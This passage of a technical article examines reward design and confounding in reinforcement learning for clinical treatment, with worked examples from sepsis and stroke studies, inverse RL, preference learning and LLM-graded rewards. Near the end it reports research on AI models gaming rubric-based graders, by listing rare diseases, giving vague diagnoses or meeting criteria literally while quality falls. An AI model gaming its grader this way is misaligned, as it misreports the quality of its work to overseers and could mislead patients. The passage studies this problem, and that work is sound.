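The right-hand side is also defined only if clinicians sometimes gave *a* in state *s*, a condition called support. Gottesman and colleagues found that, without this support, their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died. The data had no record of similar patients left untreated, so the algorithm had no bad outcomes from withholding treatment to learn from.

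All this has to hold at every decision point in a course of treatment. The woman's doctors started a vasopressor in her second window because her kidneys were getting worse, and failing kidneys also make death more likely. If the state includes her urine output, the algorithm can compare her with other patients whose kidneys were failing. But it can't account for a nurse's remark that she seemed confused, or the mottled skin a doctor noticed on her knees, if nobody entered them in the chart. Doctors and nurses make new observations like these every few hours, and some of what they see results from the previous dose.

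Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that researchers have recorded every such factor. Only people who know how doctors make these decisions can judge whether the list is complete. Even a complete chart isn't enough if the researchers lose some of its information when they summarize the patient. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the clusters as states and learned a policy. When they repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, although the patients and the algorithm were the same.

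### Sicker patients receive more treatment

The most common failure in hospital data has the name confounding by indication. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often, so treatment and death go together even when the treatment works. Here are 1,000 invented patients:

| Group | Treated | Of whom died | Untreated | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
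| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Severe patients died less often with treatment than without it, and so did mild patients. The totals in the bottom row make treatment look very harmful because 80% of the treated patients were severe, compared with 20% of the untreated.

A fair comparison applies each group's death rates to the same 1,000 patients, half of whom are severely ill. If the treated and untreated groups differ only in severity, 22.5% of patients would die if everyone were treated (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%), compared with 30% if nobody were.

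An algorithm whose state leaves out severity learns from the bottom row. With a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, its Q-value is 5.1 for treating and 9.6 for withholding treatment, so it learns to treat nobody. The algorithm estimates a death rate of 18% under that policy, but the true rate is 30%, which means 300 deaths, compared with 255 under the doctors. If the state includes severity, the Q-values are higher for treatment in both groups, at 3 against 0 for severe patients and 13.5 against 12 for mild ones.

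Liu and colleagues studied 21,189 intensive care stays of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and sorted the patients' conditions into 200 states. They concluded that when a state contained both sicker and healthier patients, the good results of the healthier patients, who were treated lightly, biased the policy against high doses for everyone in that state. They could detect such states by checking whether doctors gave different doses to two recognizable groups in the same state. If so, the doctors must be responding to something the state leaves out.

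To reduce the bias, they gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment, diagnosis and survival before clustering. They then compared the median vasopressor doses of patients with and without shock in the 15 states with the most septic shock. The medians were much closer than after ordinary clustering, though some mixing remained. The comparison did not test the policies learned from the states, so it does not show how much of the bias the weighting removed.

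Other results in the study suggest that much confounding by indication remained. The estimated value of a policy of giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid did not differ significantly from that of the clinicians' own policy. Perhaps these treatments make little difference on average, but confounding would produce the same result.

Liu and colleagues also rated 69.9% of the clinicians' actions as inferior to the learned policy's, with 99% confidence. They calculated that confidence by resampling the patients and relearning the values 100 times. Every resample still contains sicker patients who received higher doses, so this method measures the effect of chance but not the confounding. They also note that clinicians who know more about a patient than the state contains will probably achieve better results than the learned policy, even when the clinicians' estimated value is lower.

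### The Korean stroke registry

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) examined how easily a confounded gain can be mistaken for a real one. It uses a Korean stroke registry of 129,033 admissions, and its main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted since April 2018 whose condition three months later was known. After a stroke caused by a clot, doctors prescribe drugs to prevent another one. Rhee defined six actions from these drugs, such as two antiplatelet drugs together or an anticoagulant with a statin. Doctors choose among them at two points, the acute phase and discharge.

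The outcome is the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). In the standard reward, Rhee divided the score by six and made it negative, subtracted another 0.3 for a death and added 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. A second version also subtracted 0.2 if the patient's neurological condition worsened sharply in the first 72 hours. Rhee designed 14 rewards and tested five families of algorithm, though not every combination. With one common reward, no family showed a gain over the doctors. For the main analysis, Rhee then used a single algorithm with different rewards and estimated the policies' values by fitted Q-evaluation, which learns to predict the future reward of a fixed policy.

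To look for confounding, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score without using the treatments, and based the reward only on the difference between the actual score and the prediction. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who reaches 3 now counts as a success, and one predicted to score 1 who ends at 2 counts as a failure. The model explained 70% of the variation in scores. Rhee handled early worsening in the same way.

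| Outcome measured at | Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| 3 months | Standard, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| 3 months | Score minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| 3 months | Score minus prediction, with the original penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
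| 3 months | Score and penalty, both minus predictions | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| 1 year | Score | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| 1 year | Score minus prediction | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The gain fell from +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) to +0.0025 (p = 0.291) after Rhee removed predicted prognosis from both parts of the reward. Even the larger gain is only 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, and Rhee takes one whole point as the smallest difference that matters clinically.

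The one-year analysis covers 35,744 of the patients and shows the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to the three-month score. But because the patients and hospitals are largely the same, the analysis does not show that the pattern would appear elsewhere.

Rhee also checked the result without reinforcement learning. One pair of models predicted outcomes with and without a statin, and the estimated benefit fell by 75% when Rhee subtracted predicted prognosis. A direct analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in repeat strokes caused by clots in any of three treatment comparisons, although it found slightly fewer deaths with two antiplatelet drugs.

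Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. On this account, the three-month score mostly reflects how sick patients were when they arrived, so differences in severity look like a benefit of the policy in the evaluation.

### What the subtraction should have done

The algebra does not support that explanation as it stands. Let $b(s_0)$ be a prediction based only on the patient's condition at the start. With two decision points, subtracting it from the terminal reward changes the value of a policy π to

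$$V_b(\pi) \;=\; V(\pi) \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\,b(s_0)\,]$$

The subtracted term does not depend on π, because patients arrive in the same condition whichever policy then treats them. Subtracting it changes the values of the doctors' policy and the learned policy by the same amount, so an exact evaluation of two fixed policies would have given the same gain before and after.

In the example of 1,000 invented patients, subtracting the prediction matters only if the evaluation combines severe and mild patients. The predictions here are the overall death rates in each group, 42% for severe patients and 9% for mild ones. Among severe patients, the death rate was 2 percentage points below the prediction for those who were treated and 8 points above it for those who were not. That gap of 10 points is the same as it was without the subtraction. The gap for mild patients is also unchanged, at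 5 points.

An evaluation without data on severity gives a very different result. Treatment looks 15 points worse before the subtraction and 4.8 points better after it. The second figure is closer to the correct average benefit of 7.5 points. The subtraction can therefore change a result when the evaluation has not properly adjusted for the patient's starting condition. The fall in Rhee's estimate suggests a failure of this kind, which could have several causes.

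When Rhee subtracted the prediction, the three-month reward also lost its extra penalty for death and its bonus for a good recovery. This may explain some of the fall at three months, but neither one-year formula had those terms, and the gain still vanished at one year.

Rhee also appears to have trained a new policy for each reward. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision, was 0.21% of the patients with the standard reward and 2.5% after the subtraction. This size depends on how closely a policy matches the doctors' choices, not on the reward, so the two policies must differ. The subtraction lowers the reward for every action open to a given patient by the same amount. With exact learning it would therefore not have changed the best policy, so the change is another sign of error in the estimates.

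Missing information is another possible explanation. The prediction model used 743 features, while the state used only 421. If doctors acted on information that the prediction model included but the state left out, the original evaluation was confounded by indication, and the subtraction removed part of that confounding.

However, the larger set may also have included measures that treatment had affected. Rhee describes its 743 features as baseline ones, but removed only six treatment indicators to get them. To make the smaller state, Rhee also removed length of stay and the patient's disability and stroke severity at discharge. If those measures stayed in the prediction model, it was partly predicting from the results of treatment, and the subtraction would have removed some real benefit along with the confounding. The argument that every policy loses the same amount would then not apply.

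The remaining possible explanation is that the neural network predicts prognosis inaccurately. Prognosis accounts for most of the variation in the outcome and the estimated gain is tiny, so even a slight error in predicting prognosis can be larger than the gain. The statin comparison provides some evidence for this explanation, because subtracting a baseline prediction reduced the estimated benefit by three quarters. That subtraction should not change a correct comparison between treated and untreated patients with the same baseline.

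Removing prognosis from the three-month score alone lowered the estimated gain by 0.0167, to well below zero, but removing it from the penalty as well raised the gain by 0.0090. Rhee expresses the first change as 218.6% of the total fall. A share that large is hard to interpret as the contribution of a cause.

The fall is a good reason to distrust the gain of +0.0101, but it does not show that severity in the reward produced that gain or that +0.0025 is the correct figure. Rhee calls the subtraction a stress test, not a causal remedy, and it is safer to use it that way.

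It is one step in a six-step checklist that Rhee proposes for studies of this kind:

1. Use fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on the algorithm's own Q-values if they give an estimate at least twice as large.
2. Before using methods that reweight patients, check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the gain.
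4. Remove predicted prognosis from the reward and evaluate again.
5. Compare the answer with a causal method that does not use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the findings hold across subgroups.

Some checks on this list would have warned a naive reader early. In the registry, the algorithm's own Q-values overstated the gain by a factor of 5 to 131, and the effective sample size was 0.21%, or about 94 of 44,894 patients. Rhee applied the list to three well-known papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, and found fitted Q-evaluation in none of them. The list comes from experience with one registry, and nobody has yet validated it on another.

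### How strong an unrecorded cause would have to be

The third step uses the E-value, which the statisticians VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It answers a hypothetical question. Suppose an unrecorded factor is up to $k_1$ times as common in one treatment group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of death by up to $k_2$. Then it can distort the ratio between the two groups' death rates by a factor of at most

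$$B \;=\; \frac{k_1 k_2}{k_1 + k_2 - 1}$$

Among the severe patients in the invented example, the death rate was 40% with treatment and 50% without, a ratio of 0.8. Perhaps the treated patients were stronger in some way that the chart does not show. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are both 1.5, the true ratio could be as high as 0.90, and treatment still helps. If both are 2, it could be 1.07, and treatment may do harm. The E-value is the point in between at which the benefit could just disappear. To calculate it, turn the ratio over so that it is above 1, which gives 1.25, and apply

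$$E \;=\; RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

The result is 1.81. In this example, severe illness is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated patients, and it raises the risk of death at least fivefold. An unrecorded factor much weaker than severity could therefore explain the whole benefit.

Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101, and concludes that the gain passes the check for unrecorded confounders and fails only because of the reward. The claim that it passes the confounder check is doubtful. An E-value is calculated from a risk ratio, and Rhee created one by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. The standard error shrinks as the number of repeated estimates grows, so this version of the E-value depends on how the researcher counts them. Rhee's own alternatives range from 18 to 302 for the same gain.

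Researchers more often approximate the risk ratio for a continuous outcome by dividing the gain by the outcome's standard deviation, multiplying by 0.91 and taking the exponential. The standard deviation of the three-month score is 1.7 points, so the risk ratio is about 1.03 and the E-value about 1.2. By that calculation, even a weak unrecorded factor could account for the gain.

Even a properly calculated E-value has limited uses. It shows how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to explain away the estimate, but gives no evidence on whether such a confounder exists. It can also be high when the estimate is wrong for other reasons, for example because the drug chart is wrong, a dose category mixes different treatments, almost nobody received the action, or the fitted model is poor.

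For a whole policy, researchers can calculate lower and upper bounds on its value instead of a single estimate. They assume that an unrecorded factor changed a patient's odds of receiving a given dose by at most a factor of Γ (capital gamma). At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding and the two bounds are equal. As Γ rises, the gap between them widens, and at some point the learned policy is no longer certain to beat the clinicians' policy. Namkoong and colleagues, and Kallus and Zhou, published methods of this kind for sequences of decisions in 2020.

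Researchers have to choose Γ from medical knowledge, because it can't be estimated from the records. Long courses of treatment make the choice harder, since a hidden factor may influence every decision. If it can shift the odds by a factor of 1.2 in each four-hour window, the possible distortion over 13 windows is 1.2¹³, or about 11. Bounds that allow for that much distortion are often too wide to rank two policies.

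## Learning the reward from clinicians, notes and language models

Researchers wrote nearly all the rewards described so far by hand, choosing how many points to subtract for a death or a rise in the SOFA score. They can also try to infer those numbers from the judgements clinicians made when treating patients or writing about them afterwards.

### Goals inferred from treatment

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the clinicians' policy and looks for a reward under which that policy would be close to the best, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of treating low blood pressure, where the method might find that clinicians care about both raising the pressure and keeping fluid out of the lungs. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep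 Successor Features* (2019) applied the idea to vasopressors in sepsis, partly because it could help show whether clinicians' true goals match the ones they state.

Unfortunately, infinitely many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, including the clinicians'. It is also possible to take any function Φ (capital phi) of the patient's state that is zero at the end of the record, and change the reward like this:

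$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This lowers the Q-value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action doesn't change. Two rewards that differ in this way always lead to the same optimal doses, which makes the ambiguity fairly harmless.

Other ambiguities matter more. Suppose doctors start a vasopressor whenever the mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mmHg. They may be trying to save lives, to keep the pressure up for its own sake or to follow the hospital's protocol, and the records would look the same in each case. But a new drug that raised the pressure while damaging the heart would score well under a reward for pressure and badly under a reward for survival.

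Researchers choose among the candidates by adding an assumption. Bovenzi and colleagues used a version called maximum entropy, which assumes that a course of treatment is more likely the higher its total reward. The method fits the reward so that the predicted courses resemble the recorded ones on average. They applied it to 6,224 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, whose conditions were sorted into 200 states. In the 25 states with the highest rewards, patients were breathing 97% oxygen on average, compared with 21% in ordinary air. Patients who need nearly pure oxygen are usually very ill. The method may have rated these states highly because patients were often in them, rather than because doctors wanted them there. The ratings made more sense for 4,488 patients with low blood pressure, whose lactate averaged about 2 in the highest-rated states and 4.5 in the lowest-rated.

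The inferred reward also reflects clinicians' mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019), a survey, describes the aim as recovering the right reward from an imperfect policy and using it to find a better one. That can work if doctors err in different directions, because the errors partly cancel. But if most of them give too much fluid, the records don't show whether they have a mistaken belief about fluid or a real preference for it. The algorithm then infers a reward that makes the excess look correct.

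To remove the mistakes from the data, Bovenzi and colleagues learned a reward from all the patients, measured how far each treatment choice fell short of the best choice under that reward, discarded the worst half of the treatment courses and learned the reward again. But this judges each course against what most clinicians do, so it favours courses that repeat a common mistake over courses that avoid it. Whether a course was discarded also had no detectable relation to death in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis), so there is little evidence that the procedure identified bad care.

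A model of the consensus could still help find unequal treatment. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose using it this way in sepsis in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*. Bovenzi and colleagues estimated that Black patients with low blood pressure would gain more from consensus treatment than white patients would (p = 0.026). They found no such difference in sepsis, although they attribute the finding to sepsis patients in their introduction.

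### The mini-tree study

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combined inverse reinforcement learning with a search for measurements that predict death. They used data from 14,012 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, 14.5% of whom died, with one-hour windows and the usual 25 actions. A component called a mini-tree identified the pressure of oxygen in the blood and prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot) as the two measurements most important for mortality.

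Yu and Huang then built rewards from changes in three pairs of measurements. One pair was the SOFA score and a quick bedside version of it, another was blood pressure and lactate, and the third was the pair the mini-tree had found. The inverse learning step set the weight of each measurement. They tried every combination of the pairs and estimated mortality under each learned policy:

| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
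|---|---|
| SOFA scores | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure, lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen, clotting time | 14.7% |
| SOFA scores, blood pressure, lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA scores, oxygen, clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen, clotting time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' policy | 14.5% |

The best policy's estimated mortality is 3.2 percentage points below the clinicians', but this estimate comes from records alone. Yu and Huang estimated each policy's value and converted it to a death rate with a curve fitted to past patients. Patients with higher Q-values died less often, but probably largely because they were less ill, so it isn't clear that a policy with a higher value would save as many lives as the curve implies. The learned policies also recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians gave, and confounding by indication would also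 favour low doses.

It is also doubtful that the winning reward represents what the clinicians wanted. Yu and Huang took four of the six measurements from existing sepsis criteria, the mini-tree selected the other two because they predict death, and the inverse step only weighted them. The reward won on estimated mortality, an endpoint the researchers chose, rather than on how well it explained the doctors' behaviour. Under that reward, the learned policy had an estimated value of 0.23, while the clinicians' policy had −0.03. If the clinicians were pursuing this reward, they did so badly, which weakens the assumption that allowed the algorithm to infer it from their behaviour.

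A measurement that predicts death may also be a poor target for treatment. Low blood oxygen is a bad sign, but doctors can raise it by turning up the ventilator, and neither fluid nor a vasopressor raises it directly.

### Comparing whole courses of treatment

Clinicians can also supply their judgements directly. Few could say how many points a day on a ventilator should cost, but most could look at two patients' records and say which patient did better. Preference learning fits a reward to such comparisons. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

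$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two courses of treatment, $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards in a course, and the left-hand side is the probability that a clinician prefers τ₁. This probability is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if τ₁ is one point ahead, and 95% if it is three points ahead.

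Of the three hypothetical patients whom the different endpoints ranked in different orders, C was living at home as before by day 90, B was in a nursing home and A had died. Suppose nine out of ten clinicians prefer C's course to B's. The odds are 9 to 1, so the model scores C higher by ln 9, or 2.20 points. If eight out of ten prefer B's course to A's, B scores higher than A by ln 4, or 1.39 points. C is then 3.58 points ahead of A, and the model predicts that 97% of clinicians would prefer C's course to A's, although none were asked to compare the two.

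The prediction assumes that all the clinicians judge patients on one common scale. Suppose instead that five of the ten prefer A's course to B's because he had seven weeks at home before he died, and the other five prefer B's because she is alive. The model gives the two courses equal totals, just as it would if all ten found the choice difficult, although they may hold firm and opposite views. A comparison also applies only to the totals, so it does not show which of a patient's dozen or more treatment decisions made the course better.

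Comparisons take up clinicians' time, so Pace and colleagues designed an algorithm to reduce the number needed. It learns from the records how patients respond to treatment, simulates new courses and asks for comparisons of the pairs that would help most in finding the best policy. In their tests, this worked better than asking about recorded courses. They also proved a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. One part of this limit shrinks as clinicians make more comparisons, but the other depends on how well the records cover the best policy's treatments, so more comparisons don't reduce it.

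When clinicians compare recorded courses of treatment, they usually know which patients died, so their answers are open to outcome bias. Simulated courses could stop before the outcome, but then a model would have generated the patients' responses to treatment.

### Grading discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a discharge summary describing the illness, the treatment and the result, so hospitals already hold many written judgements. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade these summaries and learned a reward from the grades. (In medR, by contrast, a language model wrote the reward function.) They used 25,370 intensive care stays of sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, 3,877 of which ended in death.

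The model, GPT-OSS-120B, received the narrative parts of each summary along with the patient's initial SOFA score, length of stay and dialysis status. It had no special training for the task. Its instructions were to act as an expert in intensive care and give one of five scores:

| Score | Course of the illness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline, or one that was potentially modifiable |
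| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible decline, despite treatment |
| 3 | Survived, but with severe unresolved complications or near death |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery and significant remaining illness |
| 5 | Survived with a good recovery |

The model also rated each summary's relevance from 0 to 1, based on how informative it was about sepsis treatment. For example, one patient briefly needed a vasopressor, received two coronary stents and went home with continuing heart disease. The model gave him a score of 4 and his summary a relevance of 0.82.

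Tan and colleagues then paired patients who had different scores and treated the higher-scoring course as the preferred one. They trained a neural network to give a reward for each four-hour window, based on 48 clinical variables and the doses of fluid and vasopressor. For a pair in which course *i* scored higher than course *j*, the network's error was

$$w_{ij}\,\log\!\left(1 + e^{\,m_{ij} - (R_i - R_j)}\right)$$

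With *w* = 1 and *m* = 0, this is the usual error for the Bradley-Terry model. The margin *m* increases with the difference between the two scores, which pushes a pair scored 5 and 1 further apart than a pair scored 5 and 4. The weight *w* is the difference in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevances of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, while a pair with scores of 5 and 4 and relevances of 0.9 and 0.5 has a weight of 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Once trained, the network no longer needs the summaries.

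Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries on the same scale. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72.2% of the time, and two clinicians gave the same score 73.6% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.910 between the model and a clinician and 0.917 between two clinicians. Exact agreement on relevance was lower, at 48.7% between the model and a clinician and 51.8% between two clinicians.

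So the model scores these summaries about as a clinician would. Some of the agreement is easy to achieve, though, because scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, and the summary normally makes that clear. The clinicians also graded the same text knowing the outcome, so their agreement with the model can't show that a high score means good decisions.

### What the learned policy achieved

Tan and colleagues trained policies on the new reward and on three older kinds, using the same algorithm for all four. They then measured the distance between the clinicians' doses and each policy's doses, and tested whether patients with larger distances had worse outcomes. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity at the start. The table shows the change in outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance from each policy. Organ-support-free days are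 days in the first week when the patient was alive without a vasopressor, ventilator or dialysis. Shock counts as resolved after 12 hours with adequate blood pressure and no vasopressor.

| Reward used to train the policy | Odds of death in hospital | Organ-support-free days | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | +62% | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Survival only | +65% | −0.62 | +5.1 |
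| SOFA, lactate and survival | +65% | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| Vital-sign score and survival | +36% | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| None (random doses) | −1% | +0.21 | −4.2 |

The policy trained on summaries did about as well on mortality as the policy trained on survival alone, and it had the strongest associations with organ-support-free days and faster resolution of shock. The pattern was similar but mostly weaker in 4,404 patients from a hospital in Amsterdam.

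The random policy gives a reason to doubt these associations. It chooses doses without using any information about the patient, yet patients whose doses were further from its choices had more organ-support-free days and recovered from shock about four hours sooner, and neither result was due to chance. This is probably because a dose level chosen at random from 0 to 4 is on average 2 levels away from no drug but only 1.2 from a middle dose. Clinicians mostly gave low doses, so the patients furthest from the random policy were largely those who needed little treatment.

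Distance from the summary-trained policy could reflect severity in the same way. That policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, and patients whose treatment differed more from its recommendations received more fluid. Each standard deviation of distance went with an extra 61 millilitres per window, compared with 18 for the survival-only policy. The statistical adjustment accounted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for whether they got worse on the second day and needed higher doses.

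The definitions of two of the outcomes also include treatment. A day on a vasopressor can't count as organ-support-free, and shock can't count as resolved while the patient is on one. A policy that uses vasopressors sparingly will therefore agree best with the records of patients who score well on both measures, whether or not sparing use helped them. Tan and colleagues present their results as associations, not as evidence that the policy would improve outcomes.

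### Summaries written in hindsight

A discharge summary is poor evidence of the quality of the decisions it describes, because its author knows how the case ended and often took part in the care. After a patient dies, the summary may describe the illness as overwhelming from the start, even if it first looked treatable. If the team missed a bleed and the summary doesn't mention it, the language model can't take it into account.

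Scores at the bottom of the scale are especially vulnerable to this problem, because the difference between 1 and 2 depends partly on whether anything could have saved the patient. The instructions tell the model to judge how abrupt the death was, not whether it was explicitly preventable, but they also list "potentially salvageable components" as a sign of a 1. A death can therefore score higher if the team describes it as inevitable than if they admit that something might have been done. Training on the pairs also leads the network to rate a slow death above a quick one, although some patients would have preferred a quick death.

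Above that, the scale mostly measures patients' outcomes, because the instructions ask for the absolute quality of the outcome. A mildly ill patient who recovered despite careless treatment can score 5, while a severely ill patient whose doctors did everything right scores 3. A patient with terminal cancer who goes to a hospice scores about 3 and a similar patient who dies on the ward scores 2, so part of the reward may depend on whether a hospice bed was free.

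The summaries do contain outcomes that a survival reward misses, such as lasting disability and organ recovery. But grading notes written during the stay, with everything after the decision removed, would be better for judging decisions. Tan and colleagues suggest using such notes to learn rewards that change over time. Blinded clinicians could then grade the same notes to test whether the model can identify a good decision without seeing its result.

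### Rubrics in simulated consultations

Language models can also replace historical outcomes entirely. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in online consultations with simulated patients, played by another copy of the same model. A language model wrote most of the roughly 57,000 cases, each with a correct diagnosis. In one, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and says she takes "a blood pressure pill". The pill is lisinopril, which can cause this swelling, but she names it only if the agent asks exactly what she takes.

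After each consultation, a third language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades the agent using a rubric, a list of criteria with fixed weights:

$$R = 3\left(\tfrac{3}{9}\,\text{management} + \tfrac{2}{9}\,\text{diagnosis} + \tfrac{1}{9}\,(\text{history} + \text{communication} + \text{notes} + \text{style})\right) - \text{penalties}$$

Each mark runs from 0 to 1. The penalties, capped at 3 points in total, include 3 for a contraindicated treatment and 2 for inventing clinical information. A consultation with full marks but one contraindicated drug therefore scores 0, the same as one with the lowest marks and no penalties. Notes and style together count as much as the diagnosis. Researchers have again chosen the relative weights, this time for parts of a doctor's work instead of for outcomes.

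This approach avoids several problems with hospital records. The agent can try any question or plan without risk to a patient. The researchers control the whole case, so treatment can't depend on how sick a patient is in ways the data don't record. The grader compares the plan with the facts of the case rather than with a patient's outcome, so a lucky recovery can't make a bad plan look good.

The trained agent did better than the original model on 200 difficult test cases. The share with a good diagnosis rose from 81% to 88%, and the share in which the agent missed a warning sign fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. The grader used in training also produced these scores, so a blind comparison of the two models by physicians is stronger evidence. The physicians preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of 97 cases. On two sets of cases from an outside benchmark, its diagnoses were right 4.2 and 6.5 percentage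 points more often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The physicians' ratings also exposed a bias in automatic grading. An automatic grader typically scored the trained model 0.61 points higher on a five-point scale in cases where the physicians preferred it, and still 0.31 points higher in cases where they did not. Liévin and colleagues think the bias probably arose because training had optimized the model against similar graders.

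Other research has found agents exploiting such graders more directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports models that added rare diseases to every answer in case one was correct, or gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. Its remedy is to penalize an answer as too vague if it also matches most of the incorrect diagnoses that doctors had considered in the original case. Having doctors write the criteria, as they did for the 5,000 conversations in the HealthBench test, doesn't rule out such exploitation if a language model still applies them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that when a model grades itself against a rubric, its gains may not carry over to stronger graders. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes policies that meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall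 quality of their answers falls, and tries to repair such rubrics before training.

More importantly, the reward does not use any real patient's health outcomes. The simulator does not model what happens after the agent prescribes a treatment, so a plan's score depends on how closely it matches the grader's standard of good care. Liévin and colleagues say the method still needs testing with real patients.

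For many consultations that may be a reasonable standard, since doctors broadly agree that a patient whose lips swell on lisinopril should stop taking it. But they disagree about how much fluid to give in septic shock. A rubric for that decision could reward following the current guideline, but the evidence behind it is weak, and an agent trained on that rubric would have no way to discover a better dose.

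## Assigning credit to single decisions in a course of treatment

A reward for survival evaluates a whole course of treatment, not the individual decisions within it. Sun and Tang followed sepsis patients for up to 80 hours, divided into 20 four-hour windows with 25 possible actions in each. The algorithm is told only whether the patient was alive at the end. If the thirteenth decision was a serious mistake but the patient recovered anyway, the same good result follows all 20 decisions, and nothing in the record identifies the thirteenth as a mistake. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each decision contributed to the outcome.

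Adding patients makes the estimated effect of a single decision more precise, but only slowly. If one dose lowered the risk of death in a particular state from 20% to 19%, that would be a large effect for four hours of treatment, yet even a randomized trial would need about 25,000 patients on each dose to detect it reliably. Sun and Tang had 18,377 intensive care stays, spread over every state and all 25 actions, and only 1,089 of those stays ended in death.

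### How credit moves backwards

The usual method, temporal-difference learning, judges a decision by the situation that followed it instead of waiting for the final outcome. *DeepEN*, the study of tube feeding, gives the standard update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

The part in brackets is the temporal difference, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one based on what happened next. The learning rate η (eta) sets how much of the gap the algorithm closes at each update.

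Take the invented woman with pneumonia, who survived after three windows and earned +15. Let γ be 0.9 and η be 0.5, start every Q-value at 0, and go through her three rows in order, again and again:

| Pass | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.38 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 6.75 | 13.13 |
| 4 | 3.80 | 9.28 | 14.06 |
| After many passes | 12.15 | 13.50 | 15.00 |

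On the first pass, only the third window's value changes, moving from 0 to 7.5, halfway to its target of 15. On the second pass, the second window's target is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, and its value moves halfway there, to 3.38. The first window gets its first credit on the third pass. In a 20-window record processed this way, the first decision gets no credit until the twentieth pass.

With only one patient, all three decisions get full credit, reduced only by the discount. Data from other patients can distinguish the decisions' effects. Suppose some patients in her second state received more fluid and moved to a state from which 70% survive, while others received a vasopressor and moved to one from which 90% survive. Those next states are worth 6 and 12 points, so the two actions are worth 5.4 and 10.8 after the discount. The estimate for each next state uses every patient who passed through it,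 however they got there. A patient who received the vasopressor but died because of a mistake two days later therefore barely lowers the drug's score.

This works only if the state describes the patient well. If the extra fluid has started to leak into her lungs but no measurement shows it yet, the algorithm cannot distinguish her from patients whose lungs are dry, and it credits the fluid with their good prospects.

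### When the wrong action takes the credit

Suppose 400 patients in some state received the usual dose and 80% survived. Another five received an unusual dose that lowers the true survival rate to 70%. The chance that all five survive is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If they do, the unusual dose has an estimated Q-value of 15 before discounting, against 9 for the usual one, and the learned policy recommends the harmful dose. If the unusual dose had no effect on survival, the chance that all five survive would be 33%.

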